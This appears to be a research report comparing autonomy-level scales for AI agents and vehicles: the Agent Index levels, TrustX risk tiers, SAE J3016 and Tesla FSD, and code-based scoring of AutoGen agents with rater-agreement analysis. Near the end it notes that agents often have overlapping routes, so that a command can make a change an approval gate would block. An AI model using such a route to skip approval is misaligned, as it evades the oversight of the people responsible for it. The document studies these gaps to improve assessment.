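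In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two coders used a different five-level scale to rate how much of their work people had delegated to AI. They chose the same level only 50% of the time, though they were never more than one level apart, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.65. The coders then settled each disagreement, and the paper's results use the settled levels. A reader who saw only those levels would not know that the coders had initially disagreed on half of them.

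The same study coded the planning, implementation, review and outcome of the work separately. Agreement on those codes was 91%, with a kappa of 0.84. The codes may have been easier to apply for other reasons, but the gap suggests that one overall level can be harder to agree on than several narrower questions.

The Index's autonomy field, "Autonomy level and planning depth", combines the questions of how far ahead an agent plans and whether anyone approves what it does. These are separate, since an agent could draw up a forty-step plan and wait for permission at each step. The field's written definitions cover only the user's role, so annotators had no separate scale for planning and may have let it affect the level they assigned.

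Feng was also an annotator for the Index. His involvement probably helped the team apply the levels as he and his colleagues intended, but it makes the Index weaker evidence of how consistently outsiders would apply them.

### Different versions of L5

People who use the five levels also describe them differently, and at L5 the differences could change a rating.

| Version | What the user can do at L5 |
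|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |
| The Index's field definitions | Nothing: there are "no means for user involvement" |
| Zheng and colleagues | Intervene in extreme cases, such as with an emergency shutdown |
| TrustX | Only monitor |

The original essay also says that an L5 agent has no means for user involvement, but it allows an off-switch. Staufer and colleagues shortened the definition and left out this exception. Read literally, their version would exclude any agent with an off-switch from L5, and they found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. The annotators presumably worked from the original, which the field definition cites, but someone who had only the Index would not know that an L5 agent can have an off-switch.

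In their findings, Staufer and colleagues first write that users of Comet and another browser agent have "no means" of involvement while the agent is working, and then that users "cannot easily intervene or steer the agent until it finishes". The second description is weaker, because intervention that isn't easy may still be possible. An assessor who used the weaker description as the standard would probably put more products at L5.

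Four products, including HubSpot's Breeze, could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. If there really is no way to stop HubSpot's agents, their users would have less control than Feng and colleagues allow for at L5. L5 is the highest level, so an agent that nobody can stop would get the same rating as one with an emergency off-switch.

On its website, the 2025 AI Agent Index counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy". Developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. The page doesn't specify the lowest level that counts as frontier, so readers can't tell whether the 13 include products that reach L4 only in their most permissive setting.

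### From levels to risk tiers in TrustX

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, rates L1 and L2 as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium, and L5 as high. An assessor selects the level that fits the agent best, then also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the sensitivity of its data and whether people can reverse its actions. Autonomy is assessed again as one of the twelve, with a score of 1 if a person is involved in every action, 2 if the agent acts but a person can intervene, and 3 if there is no real-time oversight.

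| Final risk tier | Rule |
|---|---|
| Low | Every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5 |
| Medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5; L3 or L4 also raises a borderline low case to medium |
| High | Any dimension scores 3, or the agent is L5 |

The levels affect the result much less than this suggests. If every dimension scores 1, the average is exactly 1, so no low-risk agent is near the 1.5 borderline and there is no borderline score for L3 or L4 to raise. An L3 or L4 agent would normally score 2 for autonomy, which already makes it medium risk. The choice between L3 and L4, which may be the hardest one for an assessor, therefore does not affect the tier.

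L5 guarantees the high-risk tier, but an L5 agent would usually also score 3 on the autonomy dimension and end up there anyway. ARC includes seven example profiles, from an autocomplete tool for programmers to an autonomous vehicle. Removing the autonomy level from all seven would not change any of their final tiers.

The level matters most when an assessor calls an agent L5 but scores it below 3 for autonomy. An agent that runs overnight with an emergency off-switch and nobody watching is L5 under the original definition, but may not be under ARC's wording, because its user can do more than monitor. It could score 2 for autonomy because a person can intervene, or 3 because no one is overseeing it in real time. If nothing else about the agent scores 3, the choice of definition and autonomy score determines whether it is medium or high risk. A high-risk agent requires controls such as outside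 validation and continuous monitoring, and may need approval from the company's board.

ARC also requires a single level, so an assessor cannot copy the Index's ranges. Claude Code's L1–L4 would cover both low and medium risk, and Comet's L4–L5 would cover both medium and high. Under ARC, companies are supposed to reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools or deployment change, but a user who turns on automatic approval may not think of that as a change in deployment.

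The paper calls ARC "repeatable" but reports no test of whether different assessors get the same result. The paper's example scores are hypothetical, and it lists subjective scoring as a primary limitation. The people who choose the level may also work for the company that would have to pay for the extra controls, which would give them a reason to choose L4 when the definition is unclear.

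## Levels for driving automation and unmanned vehicles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale for AI agents from SAE J3016, a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued it in 2014. J3016 defines what an assessor is rating and where each level ends much more exactly than the agent scales described so far. But the manufacturer supplies most of the information needed to assign a level. When Tesla, California's vehicle regulator and an outside expert rated the same Tesla system, each used a different test, and they did not all assign the same level.

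### The driving task, the fallback and the operating conditions

The April 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), relies on three concepts. (A new edition replaced it in September 2026, so the details here are those of 2021 unless stated otherwise.)

- The **dynamic driving task** is what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, changing speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing a destination or deciding when to travel.
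- The **fallback** is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on.
- The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

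### Five questions that separate the levels

An assessor can find the level by asking five questions in order and stopping at the first "no".

1. Does the system control steering or speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it control both at once? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Does it perform the fallback whenever one is needed? If not, it is Level 3.
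5. Can it do all this in any conditions in which a typically skilled person could drive? If not, it is Level 4. If so, it is Level 5.

Each answer changes what the person in the car has to do.

| Level | The person's role while the system is on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, and supervises | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Watches the road and corrects the system | Steering and speed control on a highway |
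| 3 | Need not watch, but must take over when alerted | Driving in freeway traffic jams |
| 4 | Passenger, within the stated conditions | Driverless shuttle on a campus |
| 5 | Passenger anywhere | A car that can drive itself on any ordinary road |

The word "sustained" in the first question excludes emergency braking, which takes control of the car only for a moment. The driver's role is the same before and after, so emergency braking stays at Level 0 however sophisticated it is.

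### Classifying Super Cruise

General Motors' Super Cruise steers the car and controls its speed on highways that the company has mapped. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel, but a camera checks that they are looking at the road. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examined the owner's manuals of several such systems and found that drivers must pay continuous attention and be ready to take control.

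The first two answers are yes, because Super Cruise controls steering and speed together for long stretches. The third is no, because the driver still has to watch for hazards the system misses. Super Cruise is therefore Level 2, and the assessor doesn't need to answer any further questions.

The General Motors system's hands-free operation does not affect its level, because none of the questions concerns the driver's hands. Its restriction to mapped highways does not affect the level either, because every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has a limited domain. If General Motors redesigned the system so that drivers could read a book until it alerted them, the answer to the third question would change and the system would become Level 3.

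### What makes the criteria work

SAE assigns exactly one level to each feature in use, not to the whole car. One car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway feature and Level 4 automated parking. Staufer and colleagues' 2025 AI Agent Index rated Claude Code L1–L4 because its autonomy depends on the user's settings. SAE's approach would treat plan mode and automatic approval as separate features, each with its own rating.

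A full description of an automated vehicle includes its operating conditions as well as its level. Level 4 airport shuttles have run on enclosed tracks for decades, while a Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The less capable system therefore gets the higher level, which is right if the levels are meant to record how much a system does without a person.

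The standard also settles some mixed cases. Suppose a feature can pull over by itself when there is a clear hard shoulder but needs the driver when there isn't. It performs the fallback most of the time, so one assessor might call it Level 4, another Level 3 and a third 3.5. SAE International classifies it as Level 3 because a person still has to be ready to take over. The standard also rules out fractional levels.

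The levels do not form a perfectly consistent scale. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 changes who monitors the driving, while moving from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only where the system can drive. SAE International acknowledges that it combined two separate dimensions into one set of levels for simplicity. Kim and colleagues recommend separating them again by describing the system's capabilities and operating conditions separately from the human's role.

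SAE International also describes the levels as nominal categories, so a higher number does not mean a better system. People still treat them as a ranking. For example, some manufacturers advertise hands-free systems as "Level 2+", which suggests that they are nearly Level 3 even though the driver must still supervise them.

Even with good definitions, specialists sometimes disagree about levels. Kim and colleagues give lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, while the standard excludes it from the levels for driving automation because it intervenes only momentarily. They probably mean a system that continuously centres the car in its lane. Manufacturers use similar names for both, so an assessor who classifies by product name can easily be wrong by a level.

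Kim and colleagues also argue that manufacturers, policymakers and consumers interpret the levels differently. Their main evidence is a workshop with seven experts, which does not measure how often trained assessors would disagree.

### The manufacturer decides the level

An outsider often cannot answer the five questions by observing the car. A Level 2 car and a Level 4 car may behave identically for an hour if the driver watches the road and never has to intervene. They differ in whether the manufacturer designed the car to need that driver. SAE International accepts this, stating that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no complete set of tests can verify a level conclusively.

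The manufacturer assigns the level based on its knowledge of the feature's design and testing. Poor performance or misuse does not automatically change the level. For example, a person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still its "fallback-ready user", even though they are not ready to take over.

Defining roles by design is reasonable for a standard meant to give engineers and lawmakers a common vocabulary, since a car's level would otherwise change whenever its driver looked at a phone. But it is a serious limitation for risk assessment, where whether the driver is asleep matters more than the role the manufacturer gave them. The new edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), still defines roles this way and states that it is "not a safety standard".

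### The dispute over Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes, accelerates and makes turns while a driver supervises. In 2021, Tesla was testing the software in cars driven by selected owners. FSD's automation level mattered because a higher level could have brought those drives under the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules for testing self-driving vehicles on public roads.

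| Who | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2 | Its own description of the feature |
| DMV memo | 2 | How often the driver had to intervene |
| Koopman and Widen | 4 | What Tesla was designing the feature to do |

Tesla told the DMV in a letter that FSD was "representative of SAE L2", as The Car Guide's *Tesla Admits Full Self-Driving is Just Level-2 Autonomy* reports. According to a DMV memo quoted by International Business Times, Tesla was at Level 2, and reaching higher levels would require roughly one or two million miles per driver interaction.

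J3016 has no such test. Tesla and the DMV agreed that FSD was at Level 2 but not on what would change that. By the memo's reasoning, FSD could move up just by becoming more reliable, but under J3016 it would stay at Level 2 for as long as Tesla designed it to need a supervising driver.

Koopman (2021), a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, argued that under the standard's rule on design intent, if Tesla was developing a feature that would eventually drive safely without a human, the feature was already Level 4, even though the test version needed a driver. He and the lawyer William Widen concluded from Tesla's statements to the DMV that the test version was Level 4.

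Under the standard, a Level 4 design does not become Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it, which supports part of this argument. Koopman and Widen were right if the software in those cars was an early version of a driverless product, but Tesla was right if it was a driver-assistance product that the company hoped to replace later.

Tesla's public statements about its driving automation conflicted. According to Fortune (2021), Tesla said on its website that the current features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". But it had also advertised a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", a claim the DMV included in a false-advertising case (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). That claim is evidence for Level 4 if it is read as a statement of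 design intent. J3016 makes the manufacturer's intent decisive but has no rule for choosing between the manufacturer's conflicting accounts of that intent.

The marketing dispute went on for years. In December 2025 the DMV found that some of Tesla's claims did not match what its cars could do, as SlashGear's *California Demands Tesla Stop Calling Its Cars 'Self-Driving'* reports. In October 2026 Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after Germany called the old name misleading. The system is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026). Buyers who rely on the name would get different impressions of the system in Europe and the United States.

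Tesla's Full Self-Driving was still a Level 2 system in August 2026, when TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) appeared. A driver who uses it for 95% of trips has many more chances to stop paying attention than one who uses it once a month, but the level is the same for both.

### Rating a system from its behaviour

One response to the problem of design intent is to ignore intent and rate what a system does. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposes this for situations in which an observer knows nothing about the design, such as an encounter with an unfamiliar military vehicle. The observer records the system's actions, compares them with a list of actions a human would take, and counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. The observer then converts the result to a level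 from 1 to 5.

The proposal is theoretical, and its basic problem is that the levels do not show whether anyone was supervising the system. The count measures how far the system's behaviour differs from a human's, and a low count maps to a low level. A driverless car that drove exactly like a person would therefore get the lowest level, while an erratic one might get a high level.

A simpler measure, which Pittman attributes to Meakin, compares the number of changes a system makes to its surroundings with the number of times a supervisor interacts with it. If a robot makes 200 changes with 20 interactions, its independence is (200 − 20) / 200, or 90%. Anyone with the logs can calculate this, and it would work for a software agent too. But like Claude Code's interruption rate, the number of interactions does not show how closely anyone is watching.

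### Older scales for human and computer control

In 1978, long before J3016, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In the version that later researchers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. The computer suggests a single course of action at level 4, carries it out with the person's approval at level 5, and gives the person a limited time to veto it at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in whether it informs the person of its actions.

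Levels 5 and 6 correspond closely to the OECD's two middle levels. The upper levels distinguish agents that always report what they did from agents that report only when asked, a distinction most agent scales leave out. Agents that always report are easier to correct, even if neither kind needs permission to act.

A single number still doesn't show which part of the work the computer does. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A medical system that collects and analyses scans automatically but leaves the diagnosis and treatment to a doctor would rate high on the first two functions and low on the others.

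In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on automation. More automation generally improved people's performance while it was working, but made them worse at coping when it failed. The harm was most marked once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Risk assessors should therefore pay attention to that boundary, which a rating of "medium" can hide.

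### ALFUS and its three axes

In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began leading work on a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. It covers robots and vehicles on land, at sea and in the air, which have no common task like driving. Its developers, as Pittman quotes them, held that autonomy "cannot be separated from its context of mission and environmental complexity". ALFUS accordingly rates a system on three axes:

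- mission complexity, such as how many subtasks there are and how much coordination they require
- environmental difficulty, such as terrain, weather and moving obstacles
- human independence, such as how often and for how long an operator has to be involved

Human independence is the closest to autonomy as defined here. Mission complexity and environmental difficulty mostly describe what the system can do and where.

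Assessors build a score by breaking a mission into subtasks, scoring each one on several measures for each axis, and combining the scores using weights. Suppose a robot must drive to a damaged building and then search it. Assessors give it 8 out of 10 for human independence on the drive, where it needs little help, and 4 on the search, where an operator often steps in. With equal weights, its independence score is 6. If the search counts three times as much as the drive, the score falls to (8 + 3 × 4) / 4 = 5.

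Two teams could therefore agree on everything the robot did and still report different scores. They could also divide the mission differently, for instance by treating each floor of the building as a separate subtask. Readers can trace such a disagreement more easily than if they had only a 6 and a 5 to compare, but only if the teams publish their subtasks and weights.

ALFUS also has a summary scale from 0 to 10. A system scores higher as its missions get more complex, its environments get harder and it needs people less. The scale works if these three change together, but the invoice payer from the first section would be near the bottom for mission complexity and environmental difficulty and near the top for independence from people.

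### The Defense Science Board's objection

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, rejected autonomy levels in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force had reviewed studies funded by the department and found them of little help in designing systems. It made two main objections:

1. Levels direct attention to the computer, when success depends on how the computer and its operator work together.
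2. They suggest that a vehicle has one level for a whole mission, when control may pass back and forth many times. A drone might fly to an area by itself, then need an operator's judgment about every object it finds.

The board recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels. It said designers should instead consider which decisions to give to the machine or to people, how that division changes during a mission and across the chain of command, and what trade-offs each choice involves. According to Pittman, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues went further in 2013, arguing that discrete levels are meaningless at best and dangerous at worst.

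Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended the use of levels in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018). She argued that designers still have to decide how much of each job to automate, and that research shows this choice affects how well people understand the situation and take over when necessary. The pooled experiments on automation failure support her on this point.

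The objection about whole missions is strong against a single rating for a vehicle or an agent, but much weaker against J3016, whose levels apply only to the feature in use. A drone's flight and its search could also have separate ratings. The objection about teamwork is harder to answer because J3016 assigns roles but barely covers people and software sharing control of the same action, a gap that Kim and colleagues also criticise.

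The board was also judging levels as a design tool. A risk assessor who has to compare forty finished products would benefit from a record of who can approve or stop each action, even if a designer would learn nothing new from it.

### What carries over to software agents

J3016's unit of assessment is the most useful part to copy. For an agent, that unit would be one configuration with stated tools, permissions and approval settings.

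The questions about roles also apply to AI agents. A person may or may not check the agent's actions, and either a person or the agent itself handles failures. Most of the agent scales described so far concentrate on approval and barely mention who handles failures. Yet an agent that stops when its user doesn't answer a question is very different from one that guesses and continues.

Driving always involves steering, controlling speed and watching the road, so SAE International can list the parts of the task once and ask who does each. AI agents have no equivalent shared task. One may write code while another negotiates with suppliers, so an assessor would need a new list of subtasks for each kind of work, or questions general enough to apply to any action, such as whether a person must approve it.

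J3016 also leaves out decisions about where and when to travel. This omission matters little for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination, but the equivalent decisions may be the most important ones an agent makes. If a company tells an agent to "increase sales", the agent may decide which customers to contact, what to offer them and when to stop. A scale copied from driving would cover how the agent emailed the customers but not how it made those decisions.

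Operating conditions are also harder to define for AI agents than for cars. A car feature can be restricted to certain highways in clear weather, and J3016 requires a Level 3 or 4 feature to detect when it is leaving its domain. A company can similarly limit an agent's tools and files. But a request to "tidy up the customer records" may look routine to the agent and still require a legal judgment it was not designed to make, with nothing to signal that it is leaving its domain.

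A car can usually reduce the danger by pulling over, but an AI agent that stops partway through a task may cause harm. If it stops halfway through moving a database, both copies may be unusable. If it stops halfway through a series of payments, some suppliers may be paid twice when someone restarts the process. The safe response depends on the task, so an assessor has to check what state the agent would leave behind if it stopped.

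Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on who should pay when AI agents cause harm, shows how hard it is to apply the driving model to them. The brief borrows from British law, under which the person in a car is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. Interface proposes five levels for agents, with developers taking on more responsibility as users lose control, but acknowledges that cars have a narrower scope than agents.

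Linking liability to control is sensible, but the proposed levels also depend on how general the agent's tasks are and which outside tools it can use. Levels 1 and 2 are for agents with narrow tasks and substantial oversight. The invoice payer has a narrow task but no oversight, so its level is unclear. Under Interface's approach, the choice of level could affect whether the developer or the company using the agent bears the cost of a wrong payment.

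## Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

A driving feature's SAE level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, which outsiders often can't see. Part of a software agent's design is visible in its source code, for example in a setting that makes the agent wait for a person after each step. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used such settings to score ten open-source applications. Without running the applications, three researchers rated each one as lower, middle or higher on five attributes.

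The researchers read the orchestration code, which connects a language model to its tools, passes messages between agents and determines when they stop. Reading code is usually cheaper than running an agent and can't cause the harm a test run might. It also lets an assessor rate an agent before anyone deploys it. All ten applications use AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building systems of one or more agents, so the raters could look for the same settings in each.

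### Five attributes and their code flags

Cihon and colleagues assess "decision autonomy", which they define as a system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. Of their five attributes, two (actions and environment) describe the impact an agent could have, and the other three describe oversight. For each level they list a code flag, meaning a setting or piece of code that an assessor can look for.

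| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Code execution is off | Code execution is off, but the instructions tell the agent to "execute the function" | Nothing turns code execution off |
| Environment | Docker container, no browser settings | Docker container with browser settings | Container is off |
| Orchestration | At most one round or automatic reply | A limit above one | No limit set |
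| Human in the loop | Human input "always" | "Terminate", or a mixture | "Never" |
| Observability | A display for users | Logging, caching or tracing | None of these |

A Docker container is an isolated environment that keeps an agent from directly changing the machine it runs on, though the agent may still reach the internet.

The human-input setting is the easiest flag to interpret. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, although it may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An agent set to "terminate" runs until it receives a command to stop, and one set to "never" doesn't wait for human input once it has started.

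Other flags rely more on assumptions. Code that sets no limit on rounds or replies scores higher on orchestration, which is right only if AutoGen itself imposes no limit. The middle level for actions requires a particular phrase in the agent's instructions. If a developer wrote "call the tool" instead of "execute the function", the agent would be much the same, but a literal search would put it at the lower level.

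Cihon and colleagues report the five scores side by side as an autonomy profile rather than merging them into one level. An agent that can run any code but must ask after every step would score higher on "actions", which are closer to capability, and lower on "human in the loop".

### Scoring Dream Team

Dream Team is an application in which several agents develop software and check its quality. Its consensus scores cover all three levels:

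- **Actions: higher.** Nothing in the code turns code execution off, so the agents can do almost anything a program can.
- **Environment: middle.** The agents run in a container but have access to a browser.
- **Orchestration: middle.** The agents can exchange more than one round of messages, up to a limit.
- **Human in the loop: higher.** This is the level for agents that never wait for human input.
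- **Observability: lower.** Users have a display that shows what the agents are doing.

The human-in-the-loop score is puzzling. According to Cihon and colleagues, one of Dream Team's sub-agents requires a person, while the sub-agents that carry out the work run without one. That sounds like a mixture of settings, which is the middle level under the flags. The paper describes GraphRAG_Ollama, a data-reasoning application, similarly, yet its consensus score is lower.

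So two applications with apparently similar arrangements ended up at opposite ends of the scale, and neither got the score that the flag suggests. The raters may have considered the person's role, since the human can be "a fallback or main input", according to the paper. Agents are more independent if a person only helps when something goes wrong than if they rely on that person for instructions. That distinction would be sensible, but the flags don't include it, so another team using the same table could score both applications differently.

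### Agreement among the three raters

Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 across all the ratings, which is conventionally considered "substantial" agreement. It was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human in the loop, 0.60 for environment and 0.47 for observability, but only 0.30 for actions.

Cihon and colleagues attribute the three weaker results to what raters had to judge beyond the flags. An agent's actions may come from custom tools or from a second framework, so a rater who checks only the AutoGen settings can miss them. For observability, raters found it hard to distinguish logs that help a developer from information that gives a user meaningful awareness. For environment, an agent confined to a container may still reach other systems through their APIs, so raters had to decide how confined the agent was.

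These explanations are plausible and match the pattern in the flags. Orchestration and human in the loop each depend mainly on the value of a setting, while observability requires searching for anything that resembles a log or display. But the differences between attributes are smaller than the kappas suggest.

### Estimating raw agreement

The published scores allow a rough estimate of raw agreement. By the kappa formula, raw agreement equals chance agreement plus kappa times (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is calculated below on the assumption that the raters chose the levels in the same proportions as the consensus scores.

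Eight of the ten applications scored higher on actions and two scored middle. Chance agreement is therefore 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and raw agreement is 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32, or about 0.78. The same calculation works for the other attributes.

| Attribute | Applications at lower / middle / higher | Kappa | Chance agreement (estimate) | Raw agreement (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
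| Human in the loop | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Environment | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Observability | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Actions | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

On this estimate, the raters agreed almost as often about actions as about orchestration. Much of the gap between kappas of 0.30 and 0.67 comes from the similarity of the applications, most of which can run arbitrary code. Raw agreement was lowest for observability, so deciding who can use a log was probably a bigger problem than the kappas indicate.

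The small sample also makes the kappas unstable, especially for actions. If one of the three raters changed a single score to match the other two, raw agreement would rise by 0.07 for any attribute. With chance agreement held fixed, kappa would rise by about 0.11 for orchestration but 0.21 for actions.

Still, the low kappa for actions reflects a weakness. If the raters used only the middle and higher levels, in the assumed proportions, a second rater would have agreed with a "higher" rating about 86% of the time, but with a "middle" rating only about 44%. The raters could tell that most of the applications were powerful, but they couldn't reliably pick out the more restricted ones, which a cautious buyer would want to find.

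*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) found a similar effect when AI models rated the engineering quality of agents from their code. When the models rated whether other people could run an agent from its instructions, 74 of 80 ratings were the same, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.50. The paper therefore also measured how often the models agreed that a safeguard fell short. Agreement was 0.82 for controls on consequential actions but 0.25 for whether an agent reports its failures. An assessor who has to act on a shortfall will find this measure more useful than one coefficient for the whole scale.

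The overall kappa of 0.64 needs care for the opposite reason, because it is higher than the five attributes' average of 0.54. Of the 50 consensus scores, 25 are at the higher level, 15 at the middle and 10 at the lower, so chance agreement across all of them is only 0.38. Combining that with the average raw agreement in the table gives an overall kappa of about 0.66, close to the published figure. In effect, the raters get credit for agreeing that these applications generally score higher on actions than on observability, which is true but doesn't help anyone compare two applications on the same attribute.

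The estimate for observability relies on the paper's table of scores. Cihon and colleagues write in the text that no application scored lower on observability, but the table lists five that did and none that scored higher. The table is probably right, because they then attribute the result to open-source developers' interest in transparency and logging.

### Each click or several searches

Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs human approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several tools for finding information. They leave the question open, but suggest that the answer may depend on what kinds of action require approval.

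The first agent is less autonomous by a simple count of approvals, but for a risk assessor the two agents are much closer if the second agent's searches only read information and it always asks before changing anything. Its user can then prevent every change too. The user also sees what the agent has found before deciding, which may lead to a better decision than fifty separate requests to click.

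The answer changes if the searches can do harm, for instance by sending a confidential customer name to an outside website. An assessor therefore needs to know which actions the agent can take before anyone approves them. AutoGen's human-input setting isn't enough to determine this, because it records when an agent asks for input.

### What the settings can miss

A person can be in the loop for one agent in a system but not for more important ones. In AutoGen, for example, an agent that talks to the user can run many sub-agents that don't. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether a human is present may be misleading in such systems, because they can still contain complex and opaque interactions that the human never sees.

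An agent may also have several routes to the same action. For example, it might be able to change a file with its editing tool or with a command. If only the editing tool requires approval, the agent can use a command to make the same change without approval. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found overlapping routes in 152. They found approval or authorisation controls in 142 of those 152, but stress that the presence of a control doesn't show that it works at run time or covers every route.

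Some applications in the pilot, such as AutoGen Studio and Composio, are platforms on which users build their own agents, and those agents can differ greatly in autonomy. A single score for the platform is therefore about as uninformative as the AI Agent Index's rating of L1–L4 for Claude Code. Cihon and colleagues recommend that future studies separate platforms from finished applications.

Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, according to the study, with Composio as an exception. By default, AutoGen runs code inside a container. But seven of the ten applications received a higher environment score, the one assigned to code that turns the container off. Either developers often overrode this default or the raters based their scores on something else, such as access to outside systems. An assessor would need to know which before using default settings to estimate scores.

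The sample can't show how common any score is among agents in general, because it contains only the five most popular projects that depend on AutoGen and five more that the researchers considered significant. Closed-source products could score differently, particularly on observability, since a company may keep logs for its developers without showing them to users.

No one ran the applications to check the scores. A user might change a setting, or an agent with permission to use a browser might never open it. Cihon and colleagues suggest comparing scores from code with tests of running agents, which would help show whether the scores are valid.

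The flags are also specific to AutoGen, which Microsoft is replacing. Microsoft (2026) calls its new Agent Framework the successor, and VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* reports that AutoGen will receive fixes but no new features. The five attributes could apply to agents built with other frameworks, but assessors would need a new table of flags for each framework.

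### Automating the work

Cihon and colleagues hoped to use AI-assisted grading to extend their method to every open-source AutoGen application. Several projects in 2026 automated related work, though none of those described here assigns the same five scores.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, used a language model to classify 177,436 publicly available tools for agents as perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) or action (changing something). Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model 81% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.7, compared with 0.30 for actions in the earlier study.

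Classifying one tool is a narrower task than working out everything an application can do, which probably made agreement easier. But the tools were also more varied, with about 51% for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action. If the labelled sample had the same mixture, chance agreement would be 0.40, and a kappa of 0.7 would correspond to raw agreement of about 0.82, only slightly above the estimated 0.78 for actions.

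Stein, who co-led the earlier study, also defines autonomy more narrowly in the new paper. An agent's tools determine its "action space", or what it can do, while its autonomy depends on how someone has configured it. By this definition, the earlier study's actions attribute would not measure autonomy.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, built a program that extracts an agent program's structure from its code and draws a graph of the agents, their tools and any controls between them. It works with five agent frameworks, and they applied it to 5,399 agent programs. In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send emails. The email tool always requires approval, and the graph attaches that requirement to the tool itself.

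This comes closer to answering the question about clicks and searches, because the graph shows whether the person approves the searches or the emails. Under the human-in-the-loop flags, the example would probably count as a mixture and get a middle score, which doesn't include that detail. The graph can't show whether the research agent will hand over its work, because that depends on what the model decides when it runs. The method also excludes finished products such as Claude Code, so it would not replace the Index's product ratings.

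Once software has extracted the structure, it can check for specific gaps. *Agentproof* (2026) reports that 10 of 18 agent workflows lacked a human gate that its policy required. A human gate is a point where a person must approve the work before it continues. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes an inventory for each agent that lists its autonomy level, its approval gates and the risk of its tools. Someone who doubts the autonomy level could use this inventory to check the facts behind it.

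### Choosing which files to read

Automation doesn't remove disagreement, because the result can depend on which code the assessor reads. Naik and colleagues tested this with *AgentStripes*, which rates 40 features of an agent, including limits on how long it runs and approval for consequential actions. Three AI judges rated each of 30 agents, and fixed rules turned their ratings into a level from 0 to 7. The level measures engineering maturity rather than autonomy, but the judges had to look for many of the same safeguards.

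When a second panel of judges received the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In a separate comparison of 22 agents, where most of the panels had seen different selections of evidence, only 11 levels matched, and kappa was 0.09.

The judges saw a median of 11 files per agent, while the median agent had more than 130. They were supposed to abstain if the answer might be in a file they hadn't seen. An assessor needs to know the limit on an agent's run to score orchestration, but one judge who looked for it reported that "the main agent loop (step limit) is in files not shown".

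Naik and colleagues then selected the files differently for nine agents, giving priority to files whose names suggested a safeguard. This changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, whereas two panels that had read the same files differed on 6 of 54. None of the final levels changed, but the underlying ratings clearly depended on which files were selected. Two organisations could use the same model and criteria and still disagree because their software opened different files.

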